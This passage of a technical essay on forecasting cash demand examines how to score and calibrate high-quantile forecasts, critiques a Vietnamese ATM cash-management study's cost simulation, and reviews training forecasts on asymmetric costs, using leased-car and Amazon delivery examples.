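The errors are far from independent, because the test covers only 210 days. If an unexpected event raised orders for every note at every branch, that day would add 36 exceedances, and two such days would account for nearly all of the 76 expected. If exceedances in any two series had a correlation of 0.3, the 7,560 errors would contain as much information as about 660 independent ones, among which fewer than seven exceedances would be expected. The records also include weekends, when branches presumably pay out nothing and no forecast can be too low. Without weekends, the expected number of exceedances falls from 76 to 54.

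The difference between 0.66 for the MLP and 0.67 for ETS therefore doesn't show that either model is better. DeepAR's weakness is more believable because it appears in all four data sets and in the stock simulation.

Even when days are independent, pinball loss is noisier at high quantile levels. For a calibrated forecast with normal errors, estimating the average loss to the same relative precision takes about three times as many days at 0.99 as at 0.9, and about fourteen times as many at 0.999. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021), a study of electricity demand, concludes that scores at individual tail quantiles vary too much to rank forecasting systems.

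*Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles* (2020) points out that the score gives no practical information about which forecast is right when demand never exceeds any of the forecasts in the test. Pinball loss is then a small multiple of the average surplus, so the lowest forecast scores best. A correct 0.999 quantile has an 81% chance of covering demand on all of 210 independent days. If it does, a bank that scored forecasts at 0.999 would prefer any lower forecast that also happened to avoid a shortfall.

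Scoring at a level with a reasonable number of exceedances, such as 0.95, and also counting the exceedances is safer. Pinball loss at 0.95 still favours A over B by 13%. But over 210 days, demand would exceed A's 0.95 quantile about 30 times instead of the expected 10 or 11, so the bank would know that A's margins were too small long before it had enough data to score the 0.99 quantile.

### Correcting the margins

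*Recalibration* corrects the stated probabilities without retraining the model. The bank takes forecasts for days the model wasn't trained on and counts how often demand stayed below each stated quantile. If demand stayed below the stated 0.97 quantile on 90% of days, the bank uses that quantile when it wants the true 0.9 quantile. Sonnleitner and colleagues consider DeepAR unsuitable for central banks in its standard form, and suggest recalibrating it or giving it a broader distribution.

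For A, a simpler correction is to multiply every margin by 14,000/9,000, or about 1.56. The bank can estimate this factor from all the errors, not only the few largest ones. The correction works at the 0.99 quantile only if the errors have the assumed shape.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* tested recalibration on 14 pretrained models. Fitting the correction on the earliest 20% of forecasts and applying it to the later ones reduced the average error in the stated probabilities by 37%, compared with 67% when the 20% was picked at random. The 37% figure is the relevant one for a bank, which can only fit the correction on past forecasts.

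They also tested corrections at the 0.99 quantile with four of the models. *Isotonic recalibration* maps stated probabilities to observed ones using a curve that may take any shape as long as it never falls. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth S-shaped curve.

| Correction | Average error at 0.99, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 |
| Isotonic, fitted on levels from 0.01 to 0.99 | 1.7 |
| Isotonic, fitted on levels from 0.1 to 0.9 | 10.6 |
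| Platt scaling, fitted on levels from 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.7 |

The isotonic curve is flat beyond the levels used to fit it, so it gives the 0.99 quantile the same corrected probability as the 0.9 quantile and doubles the original error. Platt scaling extrapolates beyond those levels and has a much smaller error. But even the smallest error, 1.7 percentage points, is large for a quantile that demand should exceed on only 1% of days. If all of that error came from underestimating demand, the bank would run short on 2.7% of days, nearly three times as many as planned.

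A single correction for all days can't fix errors that cancel out across weekdays. If the margins are too small on Fridays and too large on Mondays, widening them all improves Fridays but worsens Mondays. The bank would need a separate correction for Fridays, estimated from a fifth of the data.

### Beyond the largest error on record

There can also be too little data for recalibration. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that *conformal prediction*, which sets margins from the ranked errors of $n$ held-out forecasts, loses its guarantee when the allowed share of exceedances is below $1/(n+1)$. The 0.99 quantile therefore needs at least 99 held-out forecasts, and the 0.9999 quantile needs 9,999, or about 40 years of working days. With fewer, the right margin may be larger than any recorded error.

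A tail model extrapolates from the largest errors. The usual choice is the *generalized Pareto distribution*, which describes how far errors exceed a high threshold $u$. If a share $\zeta$ of errors exceeds $u$, the margin at level $\alpha$ is

$$u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how quickly very large errors become rare. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $u+\beta\ln\bigl(\zeta/(1-\alpha)\bigr)$.

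Suppose 5% of errors exceed the threshold and $\beta$ is 10,000. At the 0.99 quantile, the margin above the threshold is 16,100 if $\xi$ is zero and 19,000 if $\xi$ is 0.2. At 0.9999, it is 62,100 if $\xi$ is zero and 123,300 if $\xi$ is 0.2. Five years of working days would provide about 70 errors above the threshold and a standard error of roughly 0.14 for $\xi$, so the bank couldn't reliably tell whether $\xi$ is zero or 0.2. This uncertainty makes little difference to the margin at 0.99 but can double it at 0.9999.

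*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines recalibration with such a tail model. In its simulations, simple estimates of the tail gave margins that were too small when there were few held-out forecasts and the level was very high. Versions that used a confidence interval to allow for uncertainty about the tail nearly always reached the required level. Their larger margins mean holding a larger stock, which a central bank may accept more readily than a commercial bank.

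*Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles* compares tail models when data are scarce by estimating a less extreme quantile from a small part of the records and testing it on the rest. With 1,000 days, for example, a bank could estimate the 0.99 quantile from 100 of them and expect about nine exceedances in the other 900. A model that extrapolates well from 100 days to the 0.99 quantile is a reasonable candidate for extrapolating from 1,000 days to the 0.999 quantile, though it may still fail there.

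### Pretrained models at high quantiles

Pretrained models now lead many forecasting benchmarks, but a high ranking is weak evidence of accuracy at the 0.99 quantile. GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, scores models by an approximation to the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. The approximation uses only the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Forecaster A's CRPS is 27% lower than B's, so such a benchmark would probably rank A first even though B scores better at 0.99.

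Many of the models were never trained on higher levels either. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a model trained on five levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so nothing in its training determines where the 0.99 quantile should be. Ansari and colleagues, however, also trained Chronos-2 on more extreme levels, partly to improve its coverage of rare events.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* also measured four models at the 0.99 quantile. The average error was 0.9 percentage points for Moirai and 1.1 for Chronos-2, but 6.6 for Chronos-T5, an older relative of Chronos-2, and 12.8 for Sundial. Some of the error for Moirai and Chronos-2 may be chance, because even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average error of about 1.2 points at this level with 50 independent test forecasts. Moirai and Chronos-2 may therefore be good enough for a bank to start from, while the other two would need a large correction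 first.

A pretrained model also leaves more data for checking the tail. The researchers had to train DeepAR on the Bundesbank's records, so they could test it only on the last part. A pretrained model needs only some past data before each forecast, so nearly all five years could be used for recalibration and testing. For one denomination at one branch, that is up to 1,400 working days, in which demand would be expected to exceed the 0.99 quantile about 14 times, compared with once or twice in the 30 test weeks.

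## Vietnamese cash machines: scoring forecasts by simulated cost

The Bundesbank study compared stocks with service levels but put no price on either. Phan, Le and Quan priced both for 84 cash machines of a large Vietnamese bank in *Uncertainty-Aware Forecasting and Inventory Optimization for ATM Cash Management in Vietnam*. They simulated a month of deliveries under each forecast and ranked the forecasts by total cost. A version of the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network, cost the least, at 16.0 million dong per machine (about \$600). The tree-based LightGBM had a better score for its forecast distributions but cost 23.6 million. They conclude that forecast scores are an unreliable guide to cost. But much of the gap between these two models may come from the way the study turned their forecasts into orders.

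### From withdrawals to a monthly bill

The records cover daily withdrawals from January 2022 to September 2025. Of 474 machines, the researchers kept the 84 with nearly complete data and used September 2025 as the test month. *Local* models learn from one machine, *clustered* models from a group of similar machines and *global* models from all 84. Point versions forecast one number for each day, while quantile versions forecast several quantiles and train on pinball loss.

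Every model then went through the same simulation:

1. The model forecasts withdrawals for each of the 30 test days.
2. The program turns the forecast into an order-up-to level, which should be the 0.99 quantile of total demand over ten days. The bank reviews each machine once a week and a delivery takes three days, so an order has to last until the next one arrives, ten days later.
3. At each review, the bank orders the difference between that level and the cash already in the machine or on its way.
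4. The program subtracts the real withdrawals day by day. If customers want more than the machine holds, the bank loses the rest of the demand.
5. Each order costs 2 million dong. Each dong in the machine costs 0.026% a day, or about 9.5% a year, and each dong of unmet demand costs 2.574%.

Suppose a machine pays out 130 million a day and has an order-up-to level of 1,750 million. At the review it holds 840 million, so the bank orders 910 million. By the time the van arrives, the machine is down to 450 million, and the delivery raises it to 1,360 million. Holding the cash over the following week costs about 1.6 million. If customers ask for 50 million more than the machine has, the shortfall costs another 1.3 million.

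The next table shows seven of the models. Coverage is the share of days on which demand stayed below the daily 0.99 quantile.

| Model | MAE (million) | Quantile loss | CRPS | Coverage | Fill rate | Cost (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, global quantile | 46.9 | 0.019 | 0.127 | 98.5% | 99.1% | 16.0 |
| N-BEATS, global quantile | 51.6 | 0.020 | 0.134 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 16.1 |
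| Random forest, local point | 58.3 | – | – | – | 96.3% | 17.0 |
| Prophet, local quantile | 64.5 | 0.030 | 0.166 | 98.4% | 99.2% | 19.1 |
| LightGBM, global quantile | 50.2 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 98.1% | 100.0% | 23.6 |
| SARIMA, local point | 70.2 | – | – | – | 86.1% | 34.4 |
| N-BEATS, local quantile | 92.6 | 0.184 | 0.370 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 55.2 |

N-BEATS is another neural network, Prophet combines a trend with seasonal patterns and holidays, and SARIMA is ARIMA with a weekly pattern.

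Phan and colleagues say that the best neural models cut costs by roughly half compared with classical methods. This is true when the comparison is with SARIMA, but the saving over the random forest is 6%. They did not simulate the bank's own refill rule, so the study can't show what the bank would save.

The four orders, on days 7, 14, 21 and 28, cost 8 million, half of the transformer's total cost. This ordering cost is the same for every forecast as long as each review leads to an order. The last order arrives on day 31, after the test ends.

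The simulation cannot have started quite as the study describes. Each machine begins with cash equal to the 0.99 quantile of three days' demand, but the first order, placed on day 7, arrives on day 10. The transformer's error figures imply that an average machine paid out about 132 million a day, so its opening stock would last about five days. The machine would then be empty until day 10, and its fill rate for the month could not be much above 83%. A fill rate of 99% would be possible if the program also placed an order at the start.

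### One score for the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) from the last section is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. R Documentation's *percentile_score* also gives an equivalent form. For a forecast distribution $F$ with quantiles $q_\alpha$ and actual demand $D$,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,D)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{D\le x\}\bigr)^2dx = 2\int_0^1 L_\alpha(q_\alpha,D)\,d\alpha.$$

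The first integral is the Brier score for the event that demand is at most $x$, added up over every amount $x$. When a forecast puts all its probability on a single amount, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so the CRPS is in the same unit as MAE. For the example machine from the first section, the correct normal forecast has an average CRPS of about 11,300, compared with an MAE of 15,958 for its median. The Vietnamese study divides its scores by a scale, which is why they are below 1.

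CRPS gives every quantile level the same weight, but the pinball loss is much smaller at extreme levels than in the middle. With a correct normal forecast, levels above 0.95 contribute only 1% of the CRPS, and those above 0.99 contribute 0.05%. This is why forecaster A in the Bundesbank section could beat B on CRPS and still score worse at the 0.99 quantile, the only one the Vietnamese bank uses.

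Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, separate two qualities that CRPS combines, calibration and *sharpness*. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and it can be measured without knowing the outcomes. They recommend choosing the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts.

In a simulated example, one forecaster knows the average for each day, so the only uncertainty is an error with a standard deviation of 1. Another uses the long-run distribution every day, which has a standard deviation of 1.41. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the long-run forecast requires a 41% larger safety margin to reach the same quantile, and its expected CRPS is also 41% higher.

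### Are LightGBM's forecasts too wide?

Phan and colleagues blame LightGBM's cost on a lack of sharpness. They argue that its prediction intervals are too wide, so the bank holds too much cash. *ATM Cash Management in Vietnam with Uncertainty-Aware Forecasting and Inventory Optimization* (Phan, Le and Quan, 2026), the slides for a conference talk, repeats this explanation and credits LightGBM with the best calibration. In the paper's table, however, LightGBM has a slightly larger calibration error than the transformer, 0.022 against 0.019.

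The study reports no interval widths, so coverage is the most useful, though indirect, test of this explanation. A 0.99 quantile that is much too high should cover more than 99% of days, but LightGBM's covers 98.1%, less than the transformer's 98.5%. LightGBM's quantile is, if anything, slightly too low on average, although it could be too high at some machines and too low at others.

The difference in cost is also too large for daily width to explain. LightGBM's total cost is 7.6 million higher even though it saves about 0.9 million in shortage costs, so its extra stock must cost about 8.5 million over the month. That corresponds to roughly 1,090 million dong of extra cash in each machine. For daily width to be the cause, LightGBM's margins would have to be about 3.5 times the transformer's. Demand would then almost never exceed LightGBM's 0.99 quantile, but it did on 1.9% of days.

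The local version of N-BEATS produces overly wide forecasts. Its 0.99 quantile covers 99.9% of days, its quantile loss is almost ten times the transformer's, and its simulated cost is 55.2 million. LightGBM's quantile loss is only 16% higher than the transformer's.

LightGBM's low CRPS may be misleading too. LightGBM has a higher MAE and a higher quantile loss than the transformer, so its 24% lower CRPS is surprising. All three quantile versions of LightGBM score between 0.096 and 0.100, while no other model scores below 0.127. The study gives the 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99 quantiles as examples of LightGBM's output but does not explain how it approximated the CRPS integral. For a correct normal forecast, averaging the quantile loss over just those three levels would give a CRPS 47% too low. Other levels would give a different error, but the scores of LightGBM and the neural networks may still not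 be comparable.

### Adding up ten daily quantiles

The order-up-to level requires a quantile of the ten-day total, which the study calculated differently for different models. It ran each neural network 500 times with randomly chosen parts switched off, which gave 500 possible paths of future demand. It then totalled each path over the ten days and took the 0.99 quantile of those totals. LightGBM forecasts each day's quantiles separately, so the study added its ten daily 0.99 quantiles.

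The two calculations give different results, as the two-day example in the first section showed. *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead*, a 2022 article, points out that means can be added across periods but quantiles cannot. OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates* shows the same with Australian gas production. Adding six monthly means gives 281.8, close to the 281.7 from simulated totals, but the interval for the total has to come from the simulation.

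Suppose the errors on ten days are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard deviation of the total is then $\sqrt{10}\,\sigma$. The two safety stocks, meaning the cash held above average demand, are

$$\underbrace{10\times 2.33\,\sigma}_{\text{adding the daily quantiles}} = 23.3\,\sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{2.33\times\sqrt{10}\,\sigma}_{\text{quantile of the total}} = 7.4\,\sigma.$$

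Adding the daily quantiles makes the safety stock 3.2 times too large. That much stock would cover ten exceptionally busy days in a row, which almost never happen if the days are independent.

A rough cost estimate shows how much this could matter. If the daily errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the MAE. Average stock is the safety stock plus about half a week's demand. All amounts are in millions of dong for 30 days, and the last column assumes the transformer's fill rate.

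| | Transformer | LightGBM, daily quantiles added | LightGBM, quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stock | 432 | 1,464 | 463 |
| Holding cost | 7.0 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| Orders | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Shortage cost | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Estimated total | 15.9 | 23.0 | 16.1 |
| Total in the study | 16.0 | 23.6 | – |

On these assumptions, the conversion explains nearly the whole gap, and LightGBM would have cost about as much as the transformer if the study had treated both alike. The close match is partly luck, since machines differ and errors on neighbouring days are probably related. If errors on every pair of days had a correlation of 0.2, adding quantiles would make the safety stock 1.9 times as large as needed, or 1.3 times with a correlation of 0.5. The unnecessary stock would cost LightGBM about 5.4 million in the first case and 3.0 million in the second, compared with 7.8 million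 if the days were independent.

Prophet's result also suggests that the conversion affected the simulated costs. Prophet is worse than LightGBM on MAE, quantile loss and CRPS, yet its cost is 4.5 million lower. The study doesn't include the method used to convert Prophet's forecasts, but Prophet can simulate whole paths, so adding quantiles was probably unnecessary.

Phan and colleagues mention the problem and call the sum of quantiles "typically conservative under positive dependence". This is true for normal demand, but the stronger the dependence, the less the sum exceeds the quantile of the total. *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform* (2025) shows that the two are equal when the variables move perfectly together, so that high demand on Monday always comes with equally extreme demand on Tuesday. *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (2025) confirms that,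 for normal and similar distributions, the high quantile of a total never exceeds the sum of the quantiles.

With rare surges, the sum of daily quantiles can even be too low. Suppose a machine pays out 100 a day but has a 0.5% chance each day of a local event that raises demand to 1,000. The daily 0.99 quantile is 100, which sums to 1,000 over ten days. But the chance of at least one event in ten days is 4.9%, so the 0.99 quantile of the total is 1,900. A bank that held 1,000 would run out almost five times as often as planned.

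If the program simulates each day's demand independently but real forecast errors tend to persist from one day to the next, the simulated totals will vary too little and the order-up-to level will be too low. A similar problem may have affected the transformer, which left 0.9% of demand unmet. With normal, independent errors, a correct 0.99 quantile of total demand would leave about 0.07% unmet. A few difficult machines or the unclear opening stock could also explain the gap.

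The researchers could settle much of the question by adding up the transformer's daily quantiles too. The rough estimate suggests that its cost would rise to about 22 million. They could also train LightGBM directly on ten-day totals, so it would need no conversion. The original mistake is easy to make because forecasting software often gives a separate interval for each day. Nixtla, which publishes a forecasting library, recommends such intervals for monitoring and reporting, and offers simulated paths for questions about several days together.

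### One day's interest or seven?

The 99% target comes from the critical fraction, with a shortage cost of 0.02574 and a surplus cost of 0.00026:

$$\frac{0.02574}{0.02574+0.00026}=0.99.$$

The shortage cost is exactly 99 times the surplus cost. The researchers seem to have chosen the target first and worked out the shortage cost from it, although they call the target "cost-justified" in their slides. They describe the shortage cost as a penalty for lost reputation but cite no measurement of it.

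The two costs also cover different periods. The bank pays the shortage cost once, when it refuses a withdrawal, but the surplus cost is for one day and deliveries come once a week. If the bank adds 1 million dong to the order-up-to level and the machine doesn't run out, the extra cash stays there for seven days and costs 1,820 dong. If the machine would otherwise have run out, the extra million goes to customers and saves 25,740 dong. The critical fraction is then

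$$\frac{25{,}740}{25{,}740+1{,}820}=0.934.$$

Even when the machine runs out, the extra cash has usually sat in it for most of the week, which lowers the fraction to about 0.93. *Stochastic Inventory Systems*, a set of lecture notes by Erkip (2020), likewise defines the holding cost per review period. A target of 99% would be right for this bank if it could restock every day, or if a refused withdrawal cost 18% of its value instead of 2.6%.

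For a machine with the transformer's errors, the higher target adds about 150 million to the safety stock. Under the rough estimate's assumptions, this raises interest over 30 days by 1.2 million and lowers shortage costs by 0.5 million. The net loss of 0.7 million is small compared with the total cost, but it is seven times the cost difference between the transformer and the global version of N-BEATS.

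### The cheaper forecast on most machines

The local random forest had a 24% higher MAE than the transformer and cost 1.0 million more on average. But the transformer was cheaper on only 31 of the 84 machines (36.9%), so the random forest was presumably cheaper on the other 53. The transformer must therefore have saved more per machine where it was cheaper. If the random forest saved 1 million at each of its 53 machines, for example, the transformer would have to save about 4.4 million at each of its 31.

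For most machines, the less accurate forecast was cheaper, at least in that month. Choosing by MAE would have selected the transformer at 78.6% of them. According to the researchers' slides, the study adds a safety margin to point forecasts based on their past errors, but the random forest's margin seems to have been too small for a 99% target. The random forest met only 96.3% of demand, but at many machines it saved enough on idle cash to offset the shortages.

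This result depends on the cost assigned to a refused withdrawal. The study includes no sensitivity analysis, but its fill rates are enough to estimate the effect. The next table holds each model's stock fixed and varies only the shortage cost.

| Cost of refusing 100 dong | Transformer | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| 2.57, as in the study | 16.0 | 17.0 | 23.6 |
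| 18.00 | 21.5 | 39.6 | 23.6 |

The random forest is cheapest on average when each 100 dong refused costs less than about 1.7. At a cost of 18, which would justify the 99% target with weekly deliveries, the transformer's lead over LightGBM shrinks from 7.6 to 2.1 million. Above about 24, LightGBM would be the cheapest of the three models because it almost never runs out. Phan and colleagues expect a higher shortage cost to increase the transformer's advantage. That seems right when the transformer is compared with point forecasts but wrong when it is compared with LightGBM, as long as the stocks stay the same.

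No model was cheapest at every machine. The global N-BEATS model beat the transformer on about 60% of machines, and according to the slides, the transformer won at only 4 of the 28 machines with the lowest demand. The researchers therefore recommend tracking costs at each machine and switching models when another becomes cheaper. This is sensible in principle, but a month is a short period on which to base the choice. One day without cash costs an average machine about 3.4 million, and two or three such days across the whole network would equal the difference in average cost between N-BEATS and the transformer.

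### A single September

Thirty days at 84 machines give 2,520 machine-days, and demand should exceed a correct 0.99 quantile on about 25 of them. It exceeded the transformer's quantile on about 38 and LightGBM's on about 48. Since all the machines share the same paydays and holidays, the difference of ten between the two models could be due to a single busy day.

The September test also left out the hardest period of the year. The paper's promised analysis of peak periods was to include Tet, the lunar new year, but Tet falls in January or February. Machines stocked using a model's forecasts may never run out in September but still run out before Tet, when a cash-out probably costs more as well.

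Keeping only machines with nearly complete records may have removed those with the most breakdowns or cash-outs. Like the NN5 data, the remaining records leave out unmet demand, so the simulation treats recorded withdrawals as total demand. The simulated machines also have no capacity limit, which raises the holding cost of a method that orders too much. A real machine might not have room for all of LightGBM's extra cash.

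One minor discrepancy is that the paper reports testing 30 model configurations, but its results table and its chart of "all" configurations each show 24. The design it describes also adds up to 24: three statistical models, six versions each of LightGBM, N-BEATS and the transformer, and three of the random forest. The 30 may be a mistake, or the researchers may have left out six results.

### What a simulation adds, and what it assumes

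A daily forecast score cannot account for cash left over from last week or a van that takes three days to arrive. A simulation includes both and measures a forecast's effect in money. It can also reveal mistakes in turning forecasts into orders. LightGBM's daily quantiles look reasonable in every score, but adding them up leads to far too much cash, which shows up only in the simulated cost.

The drawback of this realism is that the simulated cost depends on everything in the simulation, including the ordering policy. In the shop simulation by Marik and colleagues, where each order equalled the forecast, the model with the lowest cost met only 63% of demand when a shortage cost five times as much as a surplus. A shop with those costs should aim for a service level of 83%, so the simulation ranked the models under an ordering policy that such a shop should not use.

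In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, XGBoost and a random forest tied for the lowest MAE on simulated demand for truck parts, at 0.43. Their total costs were 820,000 and 750,000. Croston's method had a higher MAE, 0.52, but the lowest cost, 740,000. These totals include the costs of holding stock, ordering, rush orders, transport and poor service. The simulator sets safety stock as if demand were normally distributed, but demand for spare parts is mostly zero with occasional orders. A method may therefore do well partly because its errors happen to suit a safety-stock formula that doesn't fit the demand.

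Phan and colleagues' finding that more accurate forecasts don't always lower costs is still plausible. In Theodorou and colleagues' simulations, accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, as they do for cash machines, the most accurate method may not be the best choice, especially with short review periods and lead times. But LightGBM, the Vietnamese study's most striking example, is weak evidence for this because of the conversion.

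A bank comparing forecasts could first score the order-up-to levels themselves. At each weekly review, it would compare the level with actual demand over the next ten days, using pinball loss at 0.93. This needs no assumptions about opening stock or delivery fees, and it would reveal a bad conversion immediately. A year of reviews at 84 machines would give about 4,400 comparisons, and demand should exceed a correct level in about 300 of them. The bank could then simulate the few best forecasts over the same year, including Tet, with several shortage costs and the same conversion for every model.

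## Parcels, leased cars and shop sales: training a forecast on the cost of its errors

In the Vietnamese study, the bank's costs mattered mainly when the program turned forecasts into orders, but they can also be taken into account earlier. A forecaster can train a model on a loss that penalises shortfalls more than surpluses, shift an ordinary forecast after training, or train the model on the cost of the decisions its forecasts lead to. Most of the evidence comes from businesses outside banking that also have to commit themselves before they know demand.

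### Losses that curve

Pinball loss rises in a straight line on either side of zero. Let $x = D-Q$ be demand minus forecast, so that a positive $x$ is a shortfall. Two common alternatives are the asymmetric squared loss and the LINEX loss:

$$L_{\text{sq}}(x)=\begin{cases}p\,x^2 & \text{if } x>0\\ h\,x^2 & \text{if } x\le 0\end{cases}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{LINEX}}(x)=b\,\bigl(e^{ax}-ax-1\bigr).$$

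The asymmetric squared loss consists of two half-parabolas, with the steeper one on the shortfall side. A small increase in the forecast lowers the expected loss in proportion to $p$ times the average shortfall and raises it in proportion to $h$ times the average surplus. These two products are equal at the expectile from the first section. For the example machine, where a shortfall costs nine times as much as a surplus of the same size, the average surplus at the expectile is about 19,400 and the average shortfall about 2,150.

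LINEX is short for "linear-exponential", and Varian introduced it in 1975. When $a$ is positive, the loss grows roughly exponentially with a large shortfall and roughly linearly with a large surplus. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best forecast:

$$Q^*=\frac{1}{a}\ln E\bigl[e^{aD}\bigr],$$

which for normal demand equals $\mu + a\sigma^2/2$. The margin above the mean therefore quadruples when the standard deviation doubles, while under pinball loss it only doubles.

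| Loss | Shortfall of 10,000 ÷ surplus of 10,000 | Shortfall of 40,000 ÷ surplus of 40,000 | Shortfall of 40,000 ÷ shortfall of 20,000 | Best load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, 9 to 1 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 125,600 |
| Asymmetric squared, 9 to 1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 117,200 |
| LINEX, $a$ = 0.0001 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 11.3 | 120,000 |

Interest on leftover cash rises in a straight line, so for a cash machine only the shortfall side could need a curve. It might need one if large shortfalls do disproportionate harm. A small shortfall sends a few customers to the next machine, while a large one can empty that machine too, and customers may forgive a first refusal more readily than a second. A bank that believes this can keep the linear costs and add a term for the squared shortfall:

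$$h\cdot\max(Q-D,0)+p\cdot\max(D-Q,0)+c\cdot\max(D-Q,0)^2.$$

Suppose $c$ is just large enough that the extra term doubles the cost of a 20,000 shortfall. The best load for the example machine then rises from 125,600 to about 131,700, the 0.94 quantile. On a day when demand is twice as spread out, the best load is the 0.96 quantile. *An Integrated Method for Estimation and Optimisation* (2021) notes that quantile regression is unsuitable when costs are non-linear, and that the loss function itself has to change. That is true in principle, but with a curve this mild, pinball loss at 0.95 would do nearly as well.

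LINEX looks like a poor fit for cash. With the value of $a$ in the table, the penalty for a shortfall of 5,000 is only 1.4 times that for a surplus of 5,000, although the bank loses a fee from the first customer it turns away. The penalty for a shortfall of 100,000 is about 5,000 times that for one of 20,000, so one extraordinary payday could dominate the training. If the upper tail of demand is long enough, as in a lognormal distribution, the expected loss is infinite however much cash the bank loads.

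### 150,000 leased cars

The best-documented comparison of training and shifting concerns leased cars. A leasing company sets a car's monthly rate from the resale price it expects when the lease ends. If that forecast is too high, the rate is too low and the company loses money on the resale. If the forecast is too low, the rate is too high and some customers go elsewhere. Overestimates are the worse error here, unlike in cash forecasting, where underestimates cost more.

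In *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions*, Dress, Lessmann and von Mettenheim (2017) used data on 150,000 cars that a German manufacturer had taken back and resold between 2005 and 2015. Their models predicted the resale price as a share of the list price from 15 variables, such as age, mileage and horsepower. They held back 30% of the cars for testing and scored every method by the asymmetric squared loss, with overestimates penalised from one to ten times as heavily as underestimates.

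The researchers trained some models on an asymmetric loss. They trained others on an ordinary loss, then took a fixed percentage off every forecast. They chose this markdown to minimise the asymmetric loss on cars outside the training set. They also combined models by adding one at a time to a weighted average as long as the score improved. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Overestimates 2× as costly | Overestimates 10× as costly |
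|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, unadjusted | 67.0 | 55.1 |
| Best linear model, marked down | 57.9 | 25.4 |
| Linear quantile regression | 54.5 | 22.4 |
| Best nonlinear model, marked down | 46.5 | 22.1 |
| Neural network trained on pinball loss | 47.1 | 20.0 |
| Combination of ordinary models | 44.6 | 34.8 |
| The same combination, marked down | 41.4 | 20.2 |
| Combination including models trained on unequal losses | 41.0 | 19.7 |

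The study's recommended method, in the last row, beats the unadjusted combination by 8% at two to one and by 43% at ten to one. But the markdown alone achieves 90% of the first improvement and 96% of the second, with one extra line of code. Dress and colleagues conclude that training on unequal costs is often better, and they advise forecasters to check whether the extra effort is worthwhile.

It is also hard to tell how much of the small remaining difference comes from the loss. The best nonlinear model was a support vector regression, which was already more accurate than the neural networks, so comparing them mixes the effect of the loss with that of the model. The network trained directly on the asymmetric squared loss scored slightly worse at every unequal cost ratio than the one trained on pinball loss, although pinball loss wasn't used to judge them. The 8% and 43% are also reductions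 in a squared error, not in euros. Dress and colleagues chose that loss partly because it resembles ordinary squared error, and they acknowledge that it only approximates the lessor's costs.

Vending machines resemble cash machines more closely. According to Dress and colleagues, Crone (2002, 2010) used unequal costs to train neural networks for restocking vending machines. Unsold goods tie up capital and can deteriorate or attract burglars, while running out loses the sale immediately and some of the customer's goodwill later. Apart from deterioration, the same costs apply to cash.

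For shop sales, *Adaptation of the newsvendor model with asymmetrical loss functions for inventory management*, a paper on internet marketplaces, cites a study by Gogolev and Ozhegov (2023), who derived a training loss from the newsvendor costs and tested it on transaction records for individual products. When the costs of a shortfall and a surplus differed, forecasts trained on this loss led to lower costs than forecasts trained on a symmetric loss, as the theory in the first section would predict. A harder test would compare the method with a symmetric forecast that is shifted after training, since the leased-car results suggest that the shift alone would achieve most of the gain.

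### Shifting a finished forecast

The best constant to add to every forecast depends only on the loss and the forecast's past errors, measured as demand minus forecast. *Minimizing the expected value of the asymmetric loss* (2019) derives this constant and notes that the method works even if the forecast comes from a black box. For linear costs, the constant is the quantile of past errors at the critical fraction. For the asymmetric squared loss, it is the expectile of those errors.

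Amazon has worked out such shifts for its European delivery stations, where parcels leave for customers' homes. *Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting* (Casadei, Grupp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a forecast made a week ahead. If more parcels arrive than forecast, the station pays for overtime or hands parcels to more expensive carriers, and some arrive late. If fewer arrive, it pays idle staff and compensates delivery companies for cancelled routes. The researchers also count the revenue that Amazon will lose because late parcels make customers less loyal. This lost revenue corresponds to the $\delta V$ in the formula for mobile-money agents.

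These costs differ from station to station. German stations near the Swiss border pay higher wages, so idle staff cost them more. In Mallorca, hotels compete for workers in the high season. The researchers therefore estimated two costs per parcel for each station from its own records, giving recent weeks more weight, and assumed normally distributed errors. If an unused parcel slot costs twice as much as a parcel too many, the critical fraction is one third, so they shift the forecast down until a third of outcomes fall below it. For a station that expects 10,000 parcels with a standard deviation of 1,000, the shifted forecast would be about 9,570.

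In a test on data from 2024, the shifts would have saved \$5.1 million, or 19.8% of the \$25.7 million that error-free forecasts would have saved. On average, about 40% of each shift reduced the error and the other 60% increased it. The shifted forecasts therefore had a higher MAE than the originals, but they saved money because they reduced the expensive errors.

The size of the saving is plausible. With normal errors and linear costs, the best shift saves a share

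$$1-e^{-z^2/2}$$

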